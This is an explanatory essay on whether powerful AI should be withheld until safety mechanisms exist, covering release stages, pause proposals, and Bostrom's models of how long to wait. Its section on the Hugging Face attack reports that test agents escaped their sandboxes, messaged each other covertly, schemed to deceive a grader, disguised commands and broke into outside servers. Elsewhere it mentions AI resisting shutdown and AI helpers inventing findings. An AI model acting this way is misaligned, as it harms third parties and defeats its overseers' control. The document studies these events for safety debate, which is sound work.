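# Whether powerful AI should be withheld until safety mechanisms are established, and the asymmetry arguments on each side

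## What it means to withhold a powerful AI system

Withholding an AI system means delaying or forgoing its development, use or release. The dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some researchers, politicians and employees of AI companies argue that developers should not build or release these models until mechanisms exist to make them safe. Opponents reply that withholding a model also does harm, because the delay may benefit careless developers, well-equipped attackers and the few people who keep access.

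A developer takes several steps between deciding to train a model and letting anyone in the world copy it, and can stop before any of them. Both camps tend to talk of "pausing" or "releasing" AI as though it were one act. A model that reads a program's code and finds flaws an intruder could use to break in illustrates how much depends on the step.

### Where a developer can stop

During training, computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. If a developer decides not to train a model, there are no weights to steal, leak or misuse. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, bases its case for early regulation on this point. Its paper *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that even if a company learns from its own tests that a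 new model is dangerous and keeps it off the market, the model still exists inside the company, where someone may steal it or deploy it by accident.

Refusing to train a new model leaves existing models in place, and they can still improve. Recent gains have come increasingly from training finished models further and from using more computing power when they run, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. If the flaw finder is not trained, neither attackers nor defenders get it, and the flaws stay in the software until somebody finds them another way. Waiting may also produce an overhang, which is capability that builds up unused during a restriction and can arrive suddenly when it ends.

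Internal deployment means a company's own staff using a model, including to build further models. A company that forbids it prevents internal accidents and abuse, and keeps the model from speeding up work on its successor. That speedup has become a central worry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. A ban on internal use does not protect the stored weights from theft. A company that refuses to release a model publicly can also still use it internally. Its engineers could run the flaw finder every day, on their own products or on a competitor's, without any outsider knowing that it exists.

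The next step is to give the model to vetted outsiders. A defender-first window is a period when defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, have the model before the public does. Anthropic opened one in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that refuses to share the model with any outsiders avoids the risk that a recipient leaks or abuses it. But it also leaves flaws in the outsiders' software unrepaired and doesn't share what it knows about where to look for them.

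Hosted access for everyone goes further. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor, limit or end their use. Withholding this access stops the many people who would misuse a flaw finder if it were easy to get but would not put much effort into getting one. Determined groups may still obtain an adequate substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them the same capability for their purpose. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several such routes, including stolen weights, access bought through intermediaries, a comparable foreign model, and distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing one's answers. A substitute may be adequate for only some tasks. For example, a model may match the withheld one at finding flaws but be no help in getting repairs installed.

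A developer that offers hosted access keeps imperfect control over the system. According to a November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Customers also give up some privacy, because the provider may see what they ask and what they receive.

The last step is publishing the weights, after which anyone can copy, run and alter them, and nobody can recall them. A company that keeps its weights private prevents unmonitored use and makes its safeguards harder to remove. CFG estimates that removing a model's safety training can cost as little as 200 dollars. Keeping weights private does not stop others from publishing theirs, and the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year at the end of 2025, according to the estimate in the same update. It also keeps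 legitimate users, such as a hospital that cannot send its code to an outside company, from running the model on their own machines to find flaws. If the weights were public, a ransomware gang could run the model too, and no provider would have a record of either use.

A security engineer might therefore support training the flaw finder, using it to repair the company's own products, and giving it to software maintainers at once, but oppose a public service until the maintainers have patched the worst flaws. The same engineer might oppose open weights for much longer. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control might take nearly the opposite position, accepting the publication of a modest flaw finder's weights but opposing the training of a stronger general model and the use of the present one for research on its successor. Both positions are coherent, but neither is simply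 "for" or "against" release.

### Dual use and safety mechanisms

A dual-use capability is one that serves both protection and attack. Finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so a developer cannot simply train away the harmful use and keep the protective one. AI systems were already good at finding flaws before 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report also says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

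Safety mechanisms are the technical and institutional means of reducing such risks. Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend even when nobody is checking. Other safeguards aim to prevent users from misusing the model, such as by training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its outputs, and monitoring is meant to catch misuse that gets past them. Security measures are intended to protect the model's weights from theft. Outside evaluators test whether a model is dangerous and whether its protections work, and laws can require all of these measures or penalize their absence.

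Developers combine several safety mechanisms so that if one fails, others may still work, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. The number of layers depends on the step. The provider of a hosted flaw-finding model can refuse a request, notice a suspicious pattern and close the account. Once the weights are published, only the refusals remain, and users can remove them. At every step, evaluation could miss a dangerous ability because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

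### Whether to build, and whom to admit

People often confuse the question of whether anyone should build a given system yet with the question of who should have access yet to a system that exists. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, addresses the first question in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, at least until there is the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely. He proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, but wants companies to keep developing powerful tools that lack that combination. His proposal is a form of capability restraint, which means deliberately limiting how fast or how far AI advances, whether by one actor or by several together. Commey's analysis addresses the second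 question, starting with a laboratory that already has a dual-use model and must choose among ways of releasing it.

An argument about whether to release an existing system can fail when applied to whether to build a new one, and vice versa. If criminals can already get a tool as good as the flaw finder, there is reason to think that withholding it from defenders achieves little, but this does not justify training a far stronger model, for which no substitute exists. Similarly, even if nobody could control a superhuman system, that would not settle whether a company should let hospitals use the model it finished last month. A person can consistently want to delay building the next system and give everyone access to the current one now.

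Four asymmetries run through the arguments on both questions.

- Releasing too early and waiting too long are both errors, but one may cost far more than the other, or be much harder to undo, which is the asymmetry of errors.
- A developer that waits may fall behind one that does not, so that the lead passes to whoever takes the least care.
- Attackers may find adequate substitutes for a withheld model sooner than defenders do.
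- People who keep access to a withheld model may gain power over people who lose it.

Those who want to withhold powerful AI argue mostly from the asymmetry of errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a version of this problem for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

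### From GPT-2 to the Statement on Superintelligence

The demand to wait began with OpenAI's decision not to release the full weights of one model. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and gave fake news, impersonation and phishing as examples. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and was not sure that it was right. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

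A day later, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model. He said he was doing so because that side had so far had little thoughtful input, and he did not claim to know which side was right.

In May OpenAI moved from refusal to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions with time after each to study its effects. MIT Technology Review reported that summer that the first version was 8% of the full size and the second roughly a quarter. A version about half the full size followed in August. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the full model under agreement. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. Yet none of them had published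 a model of GPT-2's full size, and some had also adopted staged release.

In November OpenAI published the full weights. One of its partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Another had surveyed readers, who rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The company had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other developers had released larger models since August.

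People still disagree about what those nine months achieved, and the record does not settle it. The lack of visible misuse may mean that the caution worked, that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals, or that nobody was in a position to see the misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of all threats. The record does show that the delay lasted because several groups that could have ended it chose not to. The withholding was also narrow, since OpenAI had trained the model, worked with it and shared it with partners throughout. If GPT-2 had been a flaw finder, chosen researchers would have been using it for months before the public could.

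Withholding can also mean delaying a system's training. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

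Besides setting a length for the pause, the signatories said developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. They did not explain what should happen if six months passed without that confidence. They also did not ask anyone to withdraw existing models. A model for finding software flaws that was as capable as GPT-4 could have stayed on sale during the pause, but no laboratory could have trained a stronger general model, even for defenders to use.

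The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no pause followed. Six months after its publication, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". It judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but had helped make it respectable to express fear of AI. The investor Reid Hoffman thought they had undermined their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade, and other critics accused them of exaggerating what language models could do. By then Aguirre, who had organised the letter, was speaking of "slowing down" AI. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed policies including registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits, and licences for deployment that developers would earn by proving their systems safe.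 Under such a licence, unlike a pause on training, a developer could still build the system before proving it safe.

The institute returned to the question of building on October 22, 2025, with the Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it, "not lifted before" two conditions hold:

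1. there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
2. the public supports the development too, to the degree that the signatories call "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions must hold, so researchers could not lift the prohibition by agreeing among themselves, and neither could an enthusiastic public against their advice. Unlike the pause in the 2023 letter, the prohibition has no set end date. It continues by default, and those who want to build must show that the conditions are met. The text names no body to judge this, and whether anyone could meet the conditions is disputed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement of adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of its purpose, but its effect would still be a ban until the conditions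 are met.

The Statement covers only the building of AI systems, not who may use existing models. Several signatories want more AI tools, faster, for medicine and other practical problems. The prohibition would not cover a specialised tool for finding flaws, however dangerous it might be if misused.

The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports that almost 65,000 people had signed the Statement by the end of the month, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political commentator Steve Bannon. The institute's website later listed 134,015 signatories. In a US poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race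 to superintelligence, but he appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, including people who may only want rules.

No government has imposed the prohibition, but the demand has spread to company employees and members of Congress. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, asks for less than the Statement does. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the frontier deliberately, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. It would outlaw superintelligence, with no condition for lifting the ban, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. It also sets the threshold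 lower than the institute does, at systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Under the bill, the agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier models, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Dual use would make this difficult for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders need much of what would have to be removed.

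## The argument for waiting until safety mechanisms exist

The 2023 pause letter, the Statement on Superintelligence and the Sanders and Casar bill would stop different things for different lengths of time, but the case for each rests on much the same argument:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system could do very large or irreversible harm.
2. Safety mechanisms are behind capabilities, so developers cannot reliably prevent that harm today.
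3. Researchers, companies and governments can turn extra time into better safety mechanisms.
4. Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids.

Developers should therefore delay the step in question until the mechanisms exist.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true of that particular step. If extra time produced no extra safety, for example, waiting would only delay the harm.

### Two unequal mistakes

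A developer that cannot tell whether a system is safe may go ahead with a dangerous one or hold back a harmless one. Supporters of waiting think the first mistake is far worse, and this asymmetry connects the premises of their argument. A company that holds back a harmless model for a year can still release it and provide most of the benefits later, but it can never recall the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them. Waiting makes sense when the size of the harm, multiplied by how much waiting lowers its probability, exceeds the loss from the delay. If the harm is large enough, even a small reduction in risk can justify a long wait.

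The asymmetry is weaker for hosted access than for open weights. Delay can also have irreversible effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

This reasoning resembles the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids an activity that might do serious harm until somebody has shown it to be safe. The strict principle ignores what is lost by abstaining and whether anyone will learn anything in the meantime. It can even contradict itself by forbidding the delay too, since a delay might also do serious harm. The argument for waiting, by contrast, fails if too much is lost during the delay or if nobody makes good use of it.

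Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, calls his position precautionary but reaches it by weighing benefits against risks. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he grants that faster progress might bring enormous medical and economic benefits. But he argues that a doubled life expectancy is not worth much if it comes with a risk that everyone dies or loses their freedom, and that it may be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later".

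Critics compare this argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Bengio replies that the losses need not be infinite and the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. That estimate is high enough to answer the comparison with Pascal, but it is an opinion about the total risk. The argument for waiting depends on how much of that risk a delay would remove, which the estimate does not measure.

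### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often by running commands on a computer. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

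OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to break in through that flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to keep them away from the internet and one another. It also turned off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw offers a way in, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible.

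On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, where other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours of that first request, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader, although OpenAI's version made no such check. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found commands that agents had disguised as different commands, though all of these were small trials.

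The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues about the grader. On July 10 one of them found working login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and many acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. METR describes one agent that refused to join, and another that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. The attack slowed early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

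The damage was modest. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to the security firm Elastic, Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agents reached was hacking-challenge solutions in five datasets. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

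The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report is stronger evidence that safety mechanisms lag behind capabilities. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who later handled the security response did not grasp the significance of this. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the package store. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7, and the next day agents found a new way onto the internet.

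After the break-in at Hugging Face, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack by an autonomous AI system, and connected the two events the next day. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models also hacked real systems during testing.

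The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so keeping it from the public did not protect Hugging Face. The incident is a stronger argument for waiting before training such models, or before running thousands of copies of them, than for withholding finished models from customers.

### From a small accident to a large one

Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urges every frontier company to act as though the incident had happened to it.

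One can object that an incident with so little damage is poor evidence of catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and for many of them the test was impossible. OpenAI had also removed protections that its customers' models have. CyberScoop reported that when the company tested non-public models with ChatGPT's ordinary settings, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the attack. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. An agent that steals code for a better score might still refuse to shut down a hospital. Amodei's forecast is a personal judgement, and he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

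Advocates of waiting reply that the agents' aims limited the damage, while the safety mechanisms did little. One agent had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it did neither because it judged the ethical risk too great. This is an encouraging sign that alignment training has some effect, but several hundred other agents had few such scruples, and OpenAI had no second barrier if this one had chosen differently. People who want to do harm could also direct equally capable agents at targets of their choice.

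A hundredfold reduction does not settle the question either. If it applied to each agent separately, 7 of the 700 attackers would remain, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into the servers. It is unclear whether seven agents could have completed the attack without the others. METR believes that the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

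The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Still, the model's errors would have to be very large to change the basic story, which also appears in the records of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The incident is thus good evidence that safety mechanisms are behind, at least inside the companies. It also suggests a plausible route to very large harm, in which many agents cooperate towards something nobody asked for, but it does not show how bad the result could be. Defense One (2026) quoted a similarly conditional claim from Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators: "Another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory".

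Bengio gives two other reasons to think the harm could be very large. An attacker could develop biological weapons in secret and release them all at once, while defenders are still looking for a cure. He also argues that a system smarter than humans would have reason to resist being turned off if it had a goal of self-preservation, which people might give it deliberately or which might emerge from training. He acknowledges that scientists disagree about how likely this is.

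The lag extends beyond containment to interpretability and law. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day let developers check a model's motives directly. In an essay on the subject, Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. Law is even slower, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. Bengio estimates that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place.

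### Whether time becomes safety

If the danger is real and safety mechanisms lag behind, waiting helps only if somebody can use the time to catch up. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with it. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. He likens studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment. His plan for gaining the time would slow progress without halting training.

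Amodei's reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to stop at the training step. If researchers can learn only from models that already misbehave in sophisticated ways, somebody has to build those models first, so it makes more sense to train one, study it and hold back its successor. The same reasoning could justify delaying the pause again. In 2028 a developer might say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to teach anyone about superintelligence. Amodei could answer that the July transcripts already contain coordination, deception and disregard for instructions, the behaviors researchers hope to prevent in stronger systems.

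Amodei is less convincing about 2023. The models were weak, which was a reason to doubt that a pause would help alignment research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and companies could have used it to secure their weights, neither of which required a model capable of deception. Amodei now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and a pause in 2023 would have provided that too.

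How much a pause helps depends on what people do with it, as OpenAI's summer shows. Early in July the company suspended some of its tests for about two days, closed the route that agents had used to take over the package store, and started again. The agents soon found a different route, because the company had repaired the software without asking why its models kept attacking it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took longer, delaying its largest training runs and searching old transcripts with better monitoring tools. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had reinforced the cheating. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These findings suggest specific repairs,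 such as removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

Some safety mechanisms depend largely on engineering and money. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more computing power on monitoring. A company that waits a few months can reasonably expect to have more of these protections by then. The effect of a few months on alignment is harder to predict, because alignment has to hold in situations that nobody tested.

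OpenAI's investigation gives reasons for both hope and doubt. It found that training had rewarded cheating, which gives developers something definite to correct. But OpenAI also believes that the forbidden communication grew out of ordinary training in which agents may work together on the same task. OpenAI had deliberately taught the models to cooperate, and they also did so in situations where it did not want them to.

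A developer that trains its models not to cheat in the ways it has found cannot be sure that they won't cheat in other situations. If a safety method works only in the situations researchers thought of, there is still risk in the ones they missed. This makes it hard to predict how much safety another year of waiting would add.

Safety researchers also now depend on AI for some of their own work. METR's investigators judged that they could not have completed a study of this size in the time they had without it. But the AI agents that read the transcripts for them missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. One described a deceptive change that an attacking agent had submitted to Hugging Face's code, but did not make clear that it was malicious. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided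 most of the errors.

AI can therefore make a pause more productive, but researchers must spend some of the time they gain checking its work. Checking may be harder in safety research than in capabilities research, where a test score often shows whether an AI's suggestion helped. A researcher studying whether a model is deceptive may have no such score, and the model helping them may itself be deceptive.

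The evidence supports a more modest claim than Amodei's. Extra time has produced tighter security, better monitoring and a clearer account of what went wrong in training. Nobody has yet shown that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk from systems much stronger than today's.

### Carlsmith's question

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, offered a shorter form of the argument in 2026. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that humanity will be destroyed if developers do not have enough time at each stage to ensure that the next generation of systems will not destroy it. Opponents may deny that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by restraining AI. If they accept that there are and still reject restraint, Carlsmith writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" unless they can say what should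 happen in those scenarios.

The question is useful because people can answer it without agreeing on how likely disaster is. But without an estimate of that likelihood, the answer cannot show that developers should stop now. Opponents can also ask the same question about the plan to wait, which fails in some realistic scenarios where a careful country slows down while a careless one continues and builds the system that gets out of control.

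Carlsmith worries that restraint could concentrate power, help authoritarian governments or build up an overhang, so that progress jumps once the restraint ends. He thinks these harms could sometimes outweigh the benefits even when a serious risk of misalignment remains. He is most confident that we should prepare the means to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears, which he calls "building the brakes". That is a much weaker demand than a pause, and someone who thinks today's systems are safe enough could support it.

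### Whether safety only postpones the fall

All of this assumes that safety mechanisms make things safer. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, question that assumption while accepting that AI is an existential threat. They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns some broken bones into a probable death. They think that AI safety may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

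- **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- **Comparison.** If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than if we do not.
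- **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

It follows that we should not provide safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion seems highly implausible, and they challenge the reader to say which premise is false.

The puzzle applies to the case for waiting because most supporters of waiting want development to continue once safety mechanisms exist. If those mechanisms are imperfect, they might prevent an early failure but let AI reach a stage where failure would do more harm. The puzzle gives no reason to oppose a pause alone, which resembles keeping the climber near the ground.

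Cappelen and his co-authors consider three kinds of reply. One is the optimist's, that failure is not certain because safety might improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. They add that even if AI helped protect people as much as it threatened them, the balance would fluctuate, and safety would fail if the threat outweighed the protection even once.

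Another reply is that we could limit the damage when a failure comes. The philosophers think this runs into the same obstacles, but they concede that measures that work like handles fixed to the rock escape the argument. With handles, the climber might climb higher and still fall less badly, because she could grab them on the way down.

Others object that later failures matter too. The paper describes a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, yet it is plainly right. The philosophers respond that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that a safer-looking technology might attract more funding and bring them sooner. To the hope that people will learn from a failure, they reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This reply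 seems too hasty, because safety measures that prevent the large disasters need not prevent all the small, instructive ones. The agents' attack on Hugging Face taught OpenAI a good deal, even though it killed nobody and so was not a failure by the paper's definition.

The best reply, however, is to reject the comparison premise, because it assumes that people will use any gain in safety to build something more powerful. An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that AI passes through three levels of power, that a failure does 1 unit of harm at the lowest level, 10 at the next and 100 at the highest, and that development ends after the first failure. Without safety measures, AI is certain to fail at every level, so development ends at the lowest and the harm is 1. If a safety measure halves the chance of failure at every level and developers keep going, the expected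 harm is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.125 × 100, or 15.5. The measure therefore raises the expected harm from 1 to 15.5, as the philosophers predict.

If developers adopt the same measure but stay at the lowest level, the expected harm is 0.5, half what it would be without the measure. They could go through all three levels with a similar expected harm, about 0.55, only if a measure cut the chance of failure at each level to 1 in 200. A rule that forbids moving up until the mechanisms reach that standard therefore avoids the trap, although safety measures alone do not.

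Cappelen and his co-authors mention that humanity might choose not to build extremely powerful systems, but leave that possibility for later work. Their argument is still a serious warning to companies that treat each improvement in safety as permission to build more powerful systems. The reply to it depends on developers staying at their current level when the safety mechanisms for the next one are missing. If competition pushes them to the next level whenever a model seems safe enough to sell, the comparison premise is true.

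## What a delay costs, and how long a wait is worth it

Bengio's remark that the cure for cancer could come a bit later doesn't specify how much later. The length matters to the case for waiting, because its last premise is that a delay does less harm than it prevents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long to wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If so, people would die during a delay whom superintelligence could have saved.

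Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. To keep the models simple, he treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event that either goes well or kills everyone.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the chance of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when

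(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The 97% depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, with no change in quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also can't be used to decide whether to wait, since waiting is not one of its options.

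### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows a delay, during which safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction g each year. If the risk today is p₀, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). A person's expected remaining years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

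t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is not above zero.

Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk, the risk falls by a tenth each year, and 2.5% of people die each year. The death rate is Bostrom's and corresponds to 40 remaining years of life.

| Years waited | Risk at launch | People still alive | Chance of being alive and the launch succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
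| 0 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| 9 | 19.4% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 60.3% | 56.6% |

The first year is well worth waiting because it raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, while 2.5% of people die. By the tenth year the relative gain has shrunk to 2.4%, slightly less than the 2.5% lost to deaths, so it is better to launch after nine years. Bostrom's formula gives 9.4 years because it also counts the time people live while they wait.

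At that point there is still a 19% chance that the launch kills everyone. In this model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), whatever the initial risk. That threshold is about 3% if the risk halves every year, but 69% if it falls by only 1% a year. The threshold is higher when safety research is slower, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk less.

The model's estimate of deaths during a short wait is also too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's annual rate of 2.5% is three times as high because he assumes that people are as likely to die next year as in any later year. With a constant rate of 0.8%, the best wait in the example would roughly double. The best wait is probably somewhere between the two, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

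### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows the best delay for several combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Each column also includes the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life after launch twice as good | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
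| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
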